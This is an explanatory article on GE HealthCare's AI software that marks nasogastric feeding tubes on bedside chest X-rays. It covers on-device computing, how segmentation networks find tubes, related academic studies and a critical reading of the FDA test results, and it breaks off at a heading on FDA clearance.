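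The lung check would not detect that the tube's tip is outside the image, because an X-ray can show both lungs in full and still cut off the stomach. It could even flag a good image, since the lower centring recommended for tube checks could cut off the tops of a tall patient's lungs. The radiographer would then have to know that the warning doesn't matter for a tube check.

### Computing on the machine or elsewhere

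The AMX Navigate runs the algorithm on its own computer, so staff can see the marks at the bedside without an internet or hospital network connection. Sending the images to PACS requires the hospital network, as does everything that depends on PACS, including the radiologist's report.

The alternative is to send the X-ray to a server, in the hospital or in a company's cloud, which returns the marks. How much time on-device computing saves depends mostly on how the machine connects to the network. Suppose a radiographer takes an X-ray at 10:00, visits three more patients and plugs the machine into the network at 10:40. If the server needs one minute, its result arrives at 10:41, whereas the on-device result would be ready within seconds of 10:00. With a good wireless connection, the server's result would arrive at 10:01, and on-device computing would save only a minute.

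The 40-minute case resembles the practice at University College London Hospitals. Under the hospitals' rules, on-device marks could let staff remove a badly placed tube or repeat an X-ray sooner, but not start feeding sooner.

On-device analysis has a privacy advantage over the cloud because no outside company has to receive the X-ray, but a server inside the hospital has the same advantage. In either case, the image still goes to PACS, where the hospital has to protect it. GE HealthCare also advertises in its 2023 brochure that hospitals need no additional IT infrastructure, which probably matters more to a small hospital without staff to run a server.

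Updates are easier on a server. A hospital with 20 mobile machines has to update all 20, and until it finishes, the same patient could get different marks from different machines. Features already vary between versions of the suite. GE HealthCare's May 2024 product page lists the overlay that shows the location of a pneumothorax as a feature of version 2.1 only.

The algorithm does not learn from a hospital's own X-rays. GE HealthCare describes it as "nonadaptive". This keeps its behaviour consistent from one week to the next, but if it regularly misses a certain type of tube, it will keep doing so until the company changes it. The FDA database shows that the agency authorised no "predetermined change control plan", which would list future changes the company could make without a new application. GE HealthCare therefore has to assess each change, and a significant one needs a new FDA review.

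A server can also have far more computing power than a portable X-ray machine, and the hospital or cloud company can add more later. The AMX Navigate has to produce its marks within seconds on its own computer, which limits the size of the neural network. This limit may not matter much for finding a tube, which is a fairly narrow task, but it would matter more for software that searched each X-ray for dozens of conditions.

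The biggest drawback of on-device software may be that it analyses only images from machines that have it installed. A server could analyse X-rays from every machine in a hospital, whoever made them, and the FDA file describes the algorithm as a self-contained module that GE HealthCare can deploy in PACS, on a hospital server, in the cloud or on other digital X-ray systems. GE HealthCare validated the software on the AMX Navigate for the FDA application.

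At a hospital where porters take many patients to the imaging department, an AMX Navigate on the wards would not X-ray those patients. GE HealthCare has put parts of the suite on other machines before. According to its *Critical Care Suite 2.0*, the pneumothorax algorithm was available on the older AMX 240 mobile machine and two fixed systems, the Definium 656 HD and 646 HD.

### Other makers and the DeepHealth plan

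Other manufacturers also build image analysis into their scanners. The 2021 file for GE HealthCare's breathing-tube algorithm compares it with QLAB, a Philips program that outlines and measures the heart's right ventricle on ultrasound images. QLAB can run on Philips ultrasound machines, a dedicated workstation or a standard PC, so hospitals can choose where to run the analysis, much as the FDA file would allow for feeding tubes.

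GE HealthCare wants to put more AI on its X-ray machines and may use software from DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the American imaging company RadNet. GE HealthCare and DeepHealth have worked together since 2024, at first on breast cancer imaging. On December 1, 2026, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, GE HealthCare announced that it intends to expand the partnership. Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging* (2026) reports that DeepHealth's thyroid software and remote scanning system are already available for GE HealthCare's LOGIQ ultrasound machines, but that the two companies are only "exploring" on-device AI for X-ray.

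DeepHealth does have an obvious candidate. In September 2026 it announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. As Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes, the software covers four categories:

- nodules,
- consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung,
- abnormalities of the central chest and the roots of the lungs,
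- abnormalities of the space around the lungs, including pneumothorax.

Chest XRay does not cover feeding tubes, so it would complement GE HealthCare's algorithm, not replace it. The two companies' products overlap on pneumothorax.

Chest XRay uses a foundation model, a neural network that developers train broadly on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. European customers already use the same model to analyse more than 2.8 million examinations a year. Foundation models are often large, so it could be hard to run one within seconds on a mobile X-ray machine. If it is too slow, GE HealthCare could run part of the analysis on a server, but that part would need a network connection.

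## How neural networks locate a tube

GE HealthCare has published almost nothing about the design of its feeding-tube algorithm. The FDA summary mentions only "deep learning", meaning neural networks with many layers, and more than 12,000 development images from 15 sources in the United States, Canada, the European Union and India. It omits the type of network and the number of images that showed a misplaced tube. Academic groups have described in much more detail how similar systems find and mark a tube on an X-ray, though GE HealthCare's design may differ.

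### A faint line a few pixels wide

Software receives an X-ray as a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. To save computing time, researchers often shrink the image to 512 by 512 pixels. If the image covers 40 cm of the patient's body from side to side, each pixel represents about 0.8 mm, so a tube 4 mm across is about five pixels wide. In *Automatic classification of multiple catheters in neonatal radiographs with deep learning*, Henderson, Yi and colleagues (2020) shrank X-rays of newborns to about 224 pixels a side. At that size, the tube in this example would be about two pixels wide. Their network still recognised about 95% of the X-rays that showed a nasogastric tube, but it didn't have to mark where the tube was.

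Tubes can also be faint or hidden. The radiopaque line in the tube's wall is harder to see at some angles to the X-ray beam. In the oesophagus, the tube lies in front of the spine, and the dense bone obscures it. *Automatic catheter detection in pediatric X-ray images* (Yi, Babyn and colleagues, 2018) lists these problems along with lookalikes: ribs, heart-monitor wires, and other tubes that may cross the feeding tube. People struggle with some of these images too. *Deep Learning–Based Localization and Detection of Malpositioned Nasogastric Tubes* (Wang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 16.9% of portable chest X-rays were too poor to determine where a nasogastric tube was.

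Early programs traced the tube step by step. They started at a point in the neck, compared the nearby pixels with the brightness pattern of a typical tube, moved to the best match and repeated this until the line ended. Some moved down the image one row at a time, choosing the brightest of the three nearest pixels in the next row. These programs can't go back up, so they can't follow a coiled tube. Yi, Adams and colleagues report in *Computer-Aided Assessment of Catheters and Tubes on Radiographs* (2020) that all the published tracing methods assumed that the tube formed no loops, which is reasonable for a breathing tube but not for a feeding tube.

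### From pixels to a line

Newer systems use segmentation, which labels each pixel as part of the tube or not. The network doesn't have to follow the tube in any order, so it can mark a loop as easily as a straight section. A typical system works like this:

1. The software resizes the X-ray and evens out its contrast, so that images from different machines look more alike.
2. The network calculates, for every pixel, the probability that it belongs to a tube. This might be 0.93 in the middle of the tube, 0.40 where the tube crosses the spine and 0.05 in the lung next to it.
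3. The software applies a threshold. At 0.5, only the first of those three pixels counts as tube, which leaves a gap at the spine. A threshold of 0.3 would close the gap but might also mark the edge of a rib.
4. The software deletes small isolated specks and joins pieces of tube that a short gap separates, for example by fitting a smooth curve through them.
5. It follows the resulting line to the end furthest from the nose or mouth and marks that point as the tip.

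Wang, He and colleagues reviewed 41 studies in *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (2026) and reported that the U-Net is the most common type of network for steps like these. The first half of a U-Net shrinks the image in stages, so each remaining point summarises a larger area. The second half enlarges the result to the original size, and direct connections between the halves preserve the fine detail. The probability for each pixel therefore depends on a large part of the image. This matters because short pieces of tube and rib can look the same up close and can only be told apart by their wider course.

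To train the network, experts first mark the tube on many X-rays. The training program compares the network's probabilities with these marks, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training is harder because almost all of the image is background. A tube 5 pixels wide and 400 long covers 2,000 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 by 512 image, so a network that marked nothing would still classify more than 99% of the pixels correctly. To counter this, Yi and colleagues' 2018 study gave errors on tube pixels 40 times as much weight as errors on background pixels.

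Step 5, finding the tip, is easy to get wrong. If the marked line stops too early, say at the spine, the software will put the tip there. A simple rule such as "the tip is the lowest point" fails when the tube has coiled and its end points upwards. Some systems avoid these errors by training the network to mark the tip directly, as a separate target.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers usually score segmentation with the Dice score, which measures how far two marked areas overlap. If A is the set of pixels that the software marked and B the set that the experts marked, then

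Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of pixels in each set and |A∩B| is the number in both. The score is 1 if the two areas are identical and 0 if they don't touch.

Small errors lower the Dice score much more for thin structures than for wide ones. Suppose the experts mark a straight tube 4 pixels wide and 300 long, which is 1,200 pixels, and the software marks the same shape one pixel too far to the left. The two areas share 900 pixels, so the Dice score is 1,800/2,400, or 0.75. A two-pixel shift lowers it to 0.50. For a lung 200 pixels wide and 300 high, a one-pixel shift would still give 0.995. In the earlier example, one pixel was less than a millimetre. An error that small makes no difference to the patient, and the experts' own marks could easily be off by as much.

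A high Dice score can also hide a serious error. If the software marks this tube perfectly but stops 20 pixels before the tip, the two areas share 1,120 pixels and the score is 2,240/2,320, or 0.97. Those 20 pixels represent about 1.6 cm, which could be the difference between a tip in the stomach and one in the oesophagus. Good studies therefore also report the distance between the marked tip and the true tip.

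### Training on artificial tubes

Marking thin tubes by hand is tedious and takes medical knowledge, so some groups have drawn artificial tubes into real X-rays instead. Because a computer draws these tubes, their exact pixels are already known, and no one has to mark them for training.

In the 2018 study, Yi and colleagues began with a simulated cross-section of a tube, a hollow ring with a dense strip in its wall. They calculated the shadow it would cast from four angles, then drew that shadow along random smooth curves. They blended these simulated tubes faintly into 2,515 chest X-rays of adults. At first the network confused tubes with the letters that radiographers place on images, so the team added letters to the training images and trained the network to label them separately. It then picked out most of the real tubes on 35 X-rays of newborns, although it had been trained only on adult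 X-rays with simulated tubes. It sometimes marked only part of a nasogastric tube, probably because the dense strip was hard to see, and it once mistook the side of the rib cage for a tube.

Frid-Adar, Amer and Greenspan (2019), in *Endotracheal Tube Detection and Segmentation in Chest Radiographs using Synthetic Data*, applied the method to breathing tubes. Their software located the collarbones so that it could draw each artificial tube where the windpipe should be. After training on 869 X-rays with these tubes and 800 without, the network could tell quite reliably whether a real X-ray showed a breathing tube. The team then ran it on a large public collection, kept the images on which it was most confident and trained it further on 7,944 of them. This reduced its errors without anyone marking a tube by hand. But the team checked the network's tube outlines only by eye, so the study doesn't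 show how precise the outlines were.

Artificial tubes could in principle make up for the shortage of X-rays showing misplaced tubes, since a program can draw a tube into the left lung as easily as into the stomach. Neither study tried this. The drawn tube would have to follow a bronchus realistically, or the network might detect the drawing style instead of the misplacement.

The FDA file's statement of intended use refers to algorithms "trained with clinical and/or artificial data". RegDataLab's *510(k) K253502* shows that this phrase is part of the FDA's standard description for this category of software, so it is not evidence that GE HealthCare used artificial tubes.

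### Judging the whole image or finding the tube first

Locating the tube is not enough to determine whether it is safely placed. Some networks skip this step and use the whole X-ray to calculate the probability that the tube is misplaced. Training them takes less work from experts, who only have to sort the images into groups rather than mark pixels.

In *Assessment of Critical Feeding Tube Malpositions on Radiographs Using Deep Learning* (2019), Singh, Danda and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia tested neural networks that detect feeding tubes misplaced in a bronchus. They had 5,475 X-rays, of which 174 showed a tube in a bronchus. Their best network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87 on 100 test images, half of them with a tube in a bronchus. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with a misplaced tube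 than to a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The network had already been trained on 1.2 million non-medical colour images. Without that earlier training, its AUC was 0.60.

The network's AUC of 0.87 was too low for routine use. Its sensitivity was 88% and its specificity was 76%. If 3% of a hospital's feeding tubes were in the airways, the network would raise about 26 correct alarms and 233 false ones per 1,000 X-rays. It also could not flag a tube that ended in the oesophagus, because the team had grouped those images with the harmless ones.

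It was also hard to tell what the network was reacting to. For one false alarm, a heat map showed that the most influential parts of the image were unrelated to the tube, possibly the patient's blanket. Singh and colleagues suggested locating the tube directly, or segmenting the airways first and then classifying the image.

The Taiwanese study by Wang and colleagues used such a two-stage design. The first network marks the tube, its tip, the lungs and the diaphragm. The second uses these marks and the original X-ray to calculate the probability that the tube is misplaced. The team trained the system on 5,767 portable X-rays from National Taiwan University Hospital. Only 202 showed a misplaced tube, and in 12 of those the tube was in a bronchus. The doctors who labelled the images often disagreed about which tubes were in a bronchus, and a chest radiologist made the final decision.

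In tests on later images from the same hospital and on images from a branch hospital, the system flagged all seven misplaced tubes and 15 correctly placed ones. Only one of the seven was in a bronchus, so the tests provide very little evidence about the most dangerous error. The Dice score for the tube was about 0.65 at both hospitals. The marked tip was off by an average of 1.6 cm at the main hospital and 2.8 cm at the branch. The best systems for breathing tubes are off by only about 0.3 cm, according to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues. They suggest that the lower end of a feeding tube is harder to see, though the studies used different images and methods.

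The system did worse on CLiP, a public collection of chest X-rays with 267 misplaced feeding tubes. It found 74% of them, and about one in six of its alarms was correct. Some of the difference may be because CLiP includes both tubes meant for the small bowel and X-rays from fixed machines. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System*, a trial protocol, describes a system for emergency and intensive care that includes the Taiwanese model.

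In a two-stage system, one network traces the tube and a second assesses the traced line. The doctor can check whether the software has found the right line before trusting its assessment. However, if the first network loses track of the tube at the diaphragm, the second has only an incomplete line to assess. The marks from GE HealthCare's algorithm resemble the output of the first stage.

### The Korean model

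The most detailed published example of a two-stage system for nasogastric tubes comes from South Korea. For *Deep learning based dual stage model for accurate nasogastric tube positioning* (2025), Park, Moon and colleagues collected 2,627 X-rays from three hospitals. They trained the model on 1,799 images from two hospitals, tested it on another 450 from those two, and kept 378 from the third for an outside test. Four specialists labelled each tube "complete" if it was safe for feeding and "incomplete" if it wasn't. A complete tube had to reach at least 3 cm past the diaphragm. About 13% of the training images showed incomplete tubes, a much larger share than in the Taiwanese study.

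First, an nnU-Net, a version of the U-Net that adjusts its own settings to the images, marks the tube and its tip. The software then adds the marked tube to the original X-ray as an extra layer, and a second network, a ResNet-50, uses both to calculate the probability that the tube is complete.

The paper's headline Dice score of 65% is misleading because it averages 92% for the tube and 39% for the tip. The tube score is excellent for such a thin object and close to the 0.911 that GE HealthCare reports on its own test images. The tip score is poor, partly because the annotators had originally marked both ends of the tube as "tip". The 2026 review gives a range of 0.646 to 0.665 for several feeding-tube systems. That range probably includes the Korean average, which would make the model's tube marking look much worse than it was.

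Adding the marked tube to the X-ray raised the second network's AUC on the 450 test images from 0.982 to nearly 1. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of complete and incomplete tubes it classified correctly) rose from 95% to 99%. Adding the poorly marked tip as well made the results slightly worse than adding only the tube.

At the third hospital, balanced accuracy fell to 84%. Different X-ray machines are a likely reason, because 42% of that hospital's images came from Siemens machines, a make not listed in the training data. Heat maps also showed that the second network sometimes responded to text on the image or to areas away from the tube. The paper gives no result for the third hospital using the X-ray alone, without the tube marked, so it's unclear whether marking the tube first helps with unfamiliar images.

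A pilot by Park and colleagues then tested the same model, unchanged, on the 135 X-rays from the third hospital. The lead author is a different Park, but five of the nine authors had also worked on the original study. The team set a strict threshold, counting a tube as safe only if the model gave a probability above 0.90. The model passed 123 of the 128 safe tubes (96%) but rejected only six of the seven unsafe ones (86%). With just seven unsafe tubes, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 42% to almost 100%.

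The unsafe tube that passed had coiled. The first network marked it correctly, but the tube's tip appeared below the junction of the oesophagus and stomach, and the second network classified it as safe despite the loop. The team attributes this error to a lack of coiled tubes in the training data. In the five safe tubes that the model rejected, the marked line stopped partway, probably where the spine obscured the tube. A doctor looking at the marks could have spotted both kinds of error, which is a good reason to show the marks along with the verdict.

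The model may have been trained on some images from the third hospital. The pilot paper lists the hospital as a source of training data, but the original paper states that the hospital's images were used only for external testing.

| Study | Source of test images | Misplaced or incomplete tubes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Same hospital as training | 50 | 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Same hospital, later year | 1 | 0.96 |
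| | Branch hospital | 6 | 0.99 |
| | CLiP collection | 267 | 0.84 |
| Park and colleagues, original study | Same two hospitals as training | 59 | 1.00 |
| | Third hospital | 64 | 0.92 |
| Park and colleagues, pilot | Third hospital, later images | 7 | 0.97 |

The scores above 0.95 all come from tests with very few misplaced tubes or with images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The two tests on images from other hospitals that included a reasonable number of misplaced tubes gave scores of 0.84 and 0.92, which are probably the better guide to how such a model would perform in a new hospital.

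*Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a single network that classifies the placement, segments the tube and finds landmarks at the same time. Because missing a misplaced tube is the more dangerous error, the network has to meet a stricter reliability requirement for abnormal placements than for normal ones.

### General radiology models

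Researchers are also testing whether one general model can check tubes along with everything else on a chest X-ray. They use vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *CARE-X* (2026), Ranjit, Porya and colleagues at Microsoft Research India and the Indian hospital group Narayana Health trained one on about 5 million examples from public collections. The model writes reports, answers questions and marks abnormalities.

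To check tubes, CARE-X first lists every tube and line in the image. The software then queries CARE-X about each one, and if any answer is "abnormal", the whole X-ray counts as abnormal. The team also added a small classifier that returns a probability instead of words, so that a hospital could choose its own threshold. For many of the training examples, another language model, GPT-5.1, extracted from the radiologists' reports whether each device was in the right place.

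On 560 test images from the CLiP collection, the version with the classifier found 78% of the abnormal placements and correctly labeled 64% of the normal images as normal. With written answers alone, the figures were 66% and 62%. Two other radiology models did worse. MedGemma found 61% of the abnormal placements but correctly labeled only 38% of the normal images, while CheXOne found only 18% of the abnormal placements but correctly labeled 96% of the normal images.

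The team then tested CARE-X on X-rays from a heart intensive care unit at Narayana Health. Of 869 images with a tube or line, 38 showed an abnormal placement. The published likelihood ratios imply a sensitivity of about 66% and a specificity of about 77%, or roughly 25 correct alarms and 190 false ones. These figures may slightly overstate CARE-X's accuracy, because the team chose the threshold using the same images.

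Both tests pool feeding tubes with breathing tubes and lines in large veins, so neither gives a separate result for feeding tubes. Their results also can't be compared directly with the Korean ones, which come from different images and a narrower question. Still, a model that misses a third of misplaced devices and raises seven or eight false alarms for each correct one would be of little use at the bedside.

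General models may do better if they can use measuring tools. In a separate experiment, Ranjit and colleagues gave a general vision-language model software that outlines the organs and measures their widths. With the software, the model recognised enlarged vessels or similar conditions in 94% of 122 X-rays, up from 80%. CT scans had confirmed that every patient had one of these conditions, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. The team didn't try the tools on tubes.

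*RadAgents* (2025) describes how one program could mark the tube, another could mark the organs, and a short script could check whether the tip of a nasogastric tube lies inside the marked stomach. General models would then return to finding the tube before judging its placement. But a script that checks only the tip can be wrong, just as a doctor can, so it would also have to check the tube's course past the carina.

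## What GE's test measured

GE HealthCare tested how well its algorithm finds and outlines the feeding tube and the structures around it. Most of the academic groups tested whether their models could distinguish safe from unsafe tube placement, but GE didn't because its algorithm doesn't do this. GE's results take up about a page of the summary that the FDA published with its decision.

The test set contained 954 chest and abdominal X-rays that GE HealthCare had not used to develop the algorithm. They came from five sites in North America and the United Kingdom, and from machines made by at least eight manufacturers. The patients ranged from newborns to people over 65. Some images were "babygrams", single X-rays that show most of a baby's body. The set also included poor-quality images, images showing other objects such as breathing tubes, and images of feeding tubes with and without a radiopaque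 line.

Five experts, including general and paediatric radiologists, marked the structures. Each image had two readings, and arbitration settled disagreements. GE HealthCare then used these markings as the ground truth for scoring the software.

The experts presumably looked at the same X-rays as the software, so the test can't detect errors that both made. If the spine hid the end of a tube, for example, the experts would probably have recorded no visible tip, and the software would not have been counted wrong for marking none.

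GE's test is more varied than the academic tests. The Korean group tested its original model on 828 X-rays from three hospitals. The Taiwanese study by Wang and colleagues used 1,611 test images from two hospitals, but only 203 showed a feeding tube. Both groups' hospital images came from adults.

GE HealthCare doesn't state whether its five test sites were also among the 15 sources of its development images. The British test images probably came from somewhere new, since the company lists the European Union but not the United Kingdom among those sources. A company can keep its test images out of development and still train the software on hundreds of others from the same hospital, taken with the same machines and practices. The Korean model did markedly worse at a hospital that, according to the original paper, had supplied no training images.

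### The results

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which show plausible values for the true figure. The summary doesn't include the confidence level, but 95% is the convention.

| Target | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dice score | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.992 (0.982–0.997) | 0.975 (0.947–0.991) | 0.911 (0.912–0.921) | |
| Tip | 0.957 (0.935–0.973) | 0.941 (0.901–0.968) | | 1.789 mm (1.222–2.356) |
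| Side port | 0.931 (0.904–0.952) | 0.859 (0.801–0.905) | | 2.575 mm (1.731–3.420) |
| Airways | | | 0.741 (0.730–0.753) | |
| Diaphragm | | | 0.821 (0.808–0.834) | |

GE HealthCare reports that the results met its "defined passing criteria", but the summary doesn't give the criteria, so readers can't tell whether the lowest detection figure, a specificity of 0.859 for side ports, passed easily or narrowly.

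The summary also leaves out how many of the 954 images showed a tube, but this can be estimated from the intervals, which narrow as the number of images grows. If these are standard 95% intervals, they fit about 713 images with a tube and 241 without one. The algorithm would have missed the tube on 6 images and marked one on 6 images that had none.

The tip intervals are consistent with about 490 images with a visible tip and 220 without. The total is close to the 713 images with a tube, so GE HealthCare probably scored the tip only on those images. If so, about three in ten of the tubes had no visible tip, most likely because the X-ray ended too high. The side-port intervals don't give a total that matches as closely.

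The next table converts the rates into counts for 1,000 X-rays, 750 of which show a tube. The split for the tip follows the estimate above, and the split for the side port is an assumption.

| Target | Images that show it | Missed | Images that don't | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube | 750 | 6 | 250 | 6 |
| Tip | 520 | 22 | 230 | 14 |
| Side port | 500 | 35 | 250 | 35 |

The six missed tubes would do little harm when a nurse has just inserted the tube and knows it is there. The six false detections would also do little harm, since staff usually know when a patient has no feeding tube.

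Errors with the side port are harder to notice. If the algorithm misses a side port, the overlay looks the same as it would for a tube without one. A doctor who trusted the overlay could then overlook an opening in the oesophagus. A wrongly marked tip could also mislead by suggesting that the tube ends inside the image when it continues beyond the edge.

Staff would see incomplete overlays fairly often. On X-rays that show both a tip and a side port, the algorithm misses 4.3% of the tips and 6.9% of the side ports. Between about 7% and 11% of these overlays should therefore lack at least one mark, depending on how often the algorithm misses both on the same image.

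### How far off the marks are

The mean error of 1.8 mm for the tip is unusually small. The Taiwanese system's average error was about ten times as large, and even the best breathing-tube systems in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues were off by about 3 mm. GE HealthCare had about twice as many development images as the Taiwanese team, which may explain part of the difference. Its test images may also have been easier, but only a test of both systems on the same X-rays could show whether they were.

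The mean distance presumably covers only the tips that the algorithm found, because a missed tip has no distance to measure. The Taiwanese team likewise measured distance only where both the software and the experts had marked a tube.

Some errors were also much larger than the 1.8 mm average. The interval around that average is wide for a sample of about 470 tips, and it implies a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of about 6 mm. Since an error can't be less than zero, a spread more than three times the average means that most marks were very close and a few were far off. For example, if 460 marks were off by 1 mm and 10 were off by 4 cm, the average would be 1.8 mm and the interval would be almost as wide as the published one.

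Other combinations would fit too, and the ten marks in this example are only 2% of the total. But a 4 cm error could move the mark for a tip in the lower oesophagus down into the stomach. The share of marks more than, say, 1 cm from the true tip would be more useful to a hospital than the mean, but GE HealthCare doesn't report it.

### An average outside its own interval

GE HealthCare's summary reports a mean Dice score (the measure of overlap) of 0.911 for the tube, with a confidence interval of 0.912 to 0.921. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a mean has to lie inside its confidence interval.

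The Dice score is probably a misprint for 0.916. The middle of its interval is 0.9165, and the other two Dice scores in the summary are at or very near the middle of theirs. Murphy reports that the company's November announcement also gave 91.6%. This is an inference, since neither document mentions the discrepancy. The difference of half a percentage point has no practical importance, but it is odd that neither the company nor the regulator corrected the error in a document both had handled.

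Either figure is very good for such a thin object. The 2026 review lists a newer feeding-tube model that scored 0.866 on images from its developers' own hospital and 0.794 on images from elsewhere.

The airways have the lowest Dice score, 0.741, although they are much wider than a tube. This may be partly because their borders are faint on an X-ray and nothing marks where a main bronchus ends. If the experts traced each bronchus a centimetre further than the software did, the score would drop even if the software placed the carina exactly right. The carina is the most important landmark for spotting a tube in the lung, but GE HealthCare gives no separate error for it.

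The diaphragm score of 0.821 is far above the Taiwanese system's 0.43. However, the two teams may have marked the diaphragm differently, and a thin outline scores lower than a broad area.

### Presence and placement

The headline figure of 99.2% is for detecting whether a feeding tube is present on an X-ray, which is the easiest of the three tasks described in the 2026 review. The other two are locating the tube and classifying its position as right or wrong. Across the review's 41 studies, software did best at detecting tubes and worst at classifying their position.

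GE HealthCare's test used sensitivity and specificity to measure how well the algorithm detects the tube, and Dice scores and errors in millimetres to measure how accurately it locates the tube. The test didn't measure classification, because the algorithm doesn't attempt it.

A system can be much better at detecting tubes than at classifying their placement, even on the same set of images. On the public CLiP collection, the Taiwanese system found 90.5% of the feeding tubes but recognised only 73.8% of the abnormally placed ones. Ranjit and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tested CARE-X, their general radiology model, on X-rays from an Indian heart unit. It detected the presence of a tube, line or other device with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 86%. For abnormal placement, sensitivity was about 66% and specificity about 77%.

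CheXOne, another general radiology model in the same comparison, reported a device in every image, including those that had none. Its perfect sensitivity was therefore useless, because its specificity was zero. GE HealthCare's AI had a specificity of 97.5%, which rules out this problem.

The algorithm could do badly on misplaced tubes and still have a sensitivity of 99.2%. If the 6 tubes it missed, out of 713 in the test, were the only ones in a lung, it would have found every tube in the oesophagus or stomach and none in the lungs. Nothing suggests that this happened, and a tube in the lung may even be easier to see than one in front of the spine.

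The figures the company chose for its announcement may also confuse readers. Imaging Technology News describes software that helps clinicians assess the location of the tip and side port, but the two results Murphy reports, 99.2% and 91.6%, are for the whole tube. The figures for the tip and side port are lower, and readers have to go to the FDA file to find them.

### What the summary leaves out

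Four omissions make it hard to predict from the summary how useful the software would be in a hospital:

- the number of misplaced tubes among the test images,
- any results for those tubes,
- results by age group,
- any comparison of clinicians reading X-rays with and without the software.

The FDA's reviewers may have seen some of this in the full application, which is not public. GE HealthCare may therefore have studied things that the summary omits.

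The first omission matters because misplaced tubes are rare. If the company collected ordinary X-rays and about 3% of the tubes were in the airways, roughly the rate in the larger studies, the 713 tubes would have included about 21 misplaced ones. Even if the algorithm found all 21, that result would rule out only miss rates above about 13% by the usual standard. Software that misses 13% of misplaced tubes in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of finding 21 in a row (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05).

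A miss rate of 13% would mean missing about one misplaced tube in eight. To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to 1%, the AI would have to catch every misplaced tube in a test with about 300 of them. If 3% of feeding tubes are misplaced, finding 300 would take about 10,000 feeding tube X-rays. The practical alternative is to search hospital archives for misplaced tubes and add them to the test set. GE HealthCare may have done this, since it describes the images as varied in difficulty, but the summary doesn't mention such a search.

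The Taiwanese study shows how misleading a perfect score on a few cases can be. Its system flagged all seven misplaced tubes in the tests at the two hospitals, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 1.000 with an interval of 1.000 to 1.000. The interval has no width because the team calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test results, which contained no misses. Seven out of seven is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 35%. On CLiP, which has far more misplaced tubes, the same system missed about a quarter of them, although those images also differed in other ways.

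The Korean pilot by Park and colleagues also had only seven unsafe tubes, but they reported a suitably wide interval and warned that the model was not reliable enough for such tubes. GE HealthCare's summary gives no such interval.

In *Are radiology residents safe to report feeding nasogastric (NG) tubes*, Chew, McGuire and colleagues (2026) tested trainee radiologists on 20 tubes. Of these, 14 were correctly placed, 4 ended in the lower oesophagus and 2 were in the lung. This breakdown lets readers see that the test included too few tubes in the lung to reveal much about that error.

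### Newborns and adults in one average

The missing results by age matter because this is the suite's first algorithm for children. According to the 2026 review, children's X-rays are harder for software to read because the structures are smaller, the lower radiation dose reduces contrast, and several tubes and lines often overlap in a small area. The review also finds that most available algorithms were built with adult data and that few studies have tested them on children.

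Vishwanatha Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told Deutsches Ärzteblatt that AI models often work poorly in children because their developers trained them on adults. Rao helped lead an international team that took a breathing-tube model for adults and trained it further on data from several hospitals. The model then judged the position of infants' breathing tubes more accurately (*KI erkennt Lage von Beatmungsschläuchen bei Säuglingen nach zusätzlichem Training genauer*, 2026).

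GE HealthCare included children in its test, and paediatric radiologists helped mark the images. But the summary doesn't give the number of children used in testing or development, and an overall average could hide weaker results in one age group. For example, if 60 of the 713 tubes belonged to newborns and all 6 misses were among them, sensitivity would be 90% for newborns and 100% for everyone else, but still 99.2% overall.

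An error of the same size also matters more in a smaller body. A mark that is 2 cm too low might make no difference in an adult whose tube ends well inside the stomach, but in a newborn it could put the mark in the stomach when the tip is still in the oesophagus.

GE HealthCare doesn't break the results down by equipment maker either. Testing on images from eight makes of machine is a strength, because software that works on all of them is less likely to fail on another. But the first machine to run the algorithm is the company's own AMX Navigate, and the summary gives no accuracy figures for images from it.

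### Software alone, or software with a doctor

All the accuracy figures describe the algorithm working alone, but in a hospital a doctor or nurse will look at the marks and decide. The marks could help that person notice a misplaced tube, make no difference because most misplaced tubes are obvious to a trained reader, or do harm if the reader trusts a wrong mark. Measuring the effect requires a study in which clinicians read the same X-rays with and without the software. The 2026 review lists such a study of GE HealthCare's breathing-tube algorithm. For feeding tubes, the FDA summary mentions "simulated use testing" among the company's engineering checks but gives no details or results.

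GE HealthCare has a fair answer to some of this criticism. It claims that the algorithm detects and locates a tube, its tip, its side port, the airways and the diaphragm, which is what it tested. It doesn't claim that the software recognises a misplaced tube or replaces a professional's review of the X-ray, so there was no judgement about placement to test. For the FDA, it had to show that the algorithm performs as well as the earlier one for breathing tubes. By that measure the test is good, with varied images, several expert readers and an interval for every figure.

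This answer explains why there are no results for classification, but not why there are none for misplaced tubes. The claim to locate feeding tubes includes tubes in the lung, which the algorithm may be worse at locating. According to the 2026 review, developers train many algorithms mostly on correctly placed tubes, which can make the software less sensitive to the rare dangerous ones. A network trained on thousands of tubes that run down the midline could fail to trace one that turns off into a bronchus. GE HealthCare could address this by adding a row to its results with the number of misplaced tubes in the test and how often the algorithm marked those tubes and their tips correctly.

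## What the FDA's decision required

To sell its feeding-tube algorithm in the United States, GE HealthCare had to convince the FDA that the software was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. The company chose its own breathing-tube algorithm, file K211161, for the comparison. It did not have to show that doctors catch more misplaced tubes with the software, or that patients do better.

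### Clearance and approval

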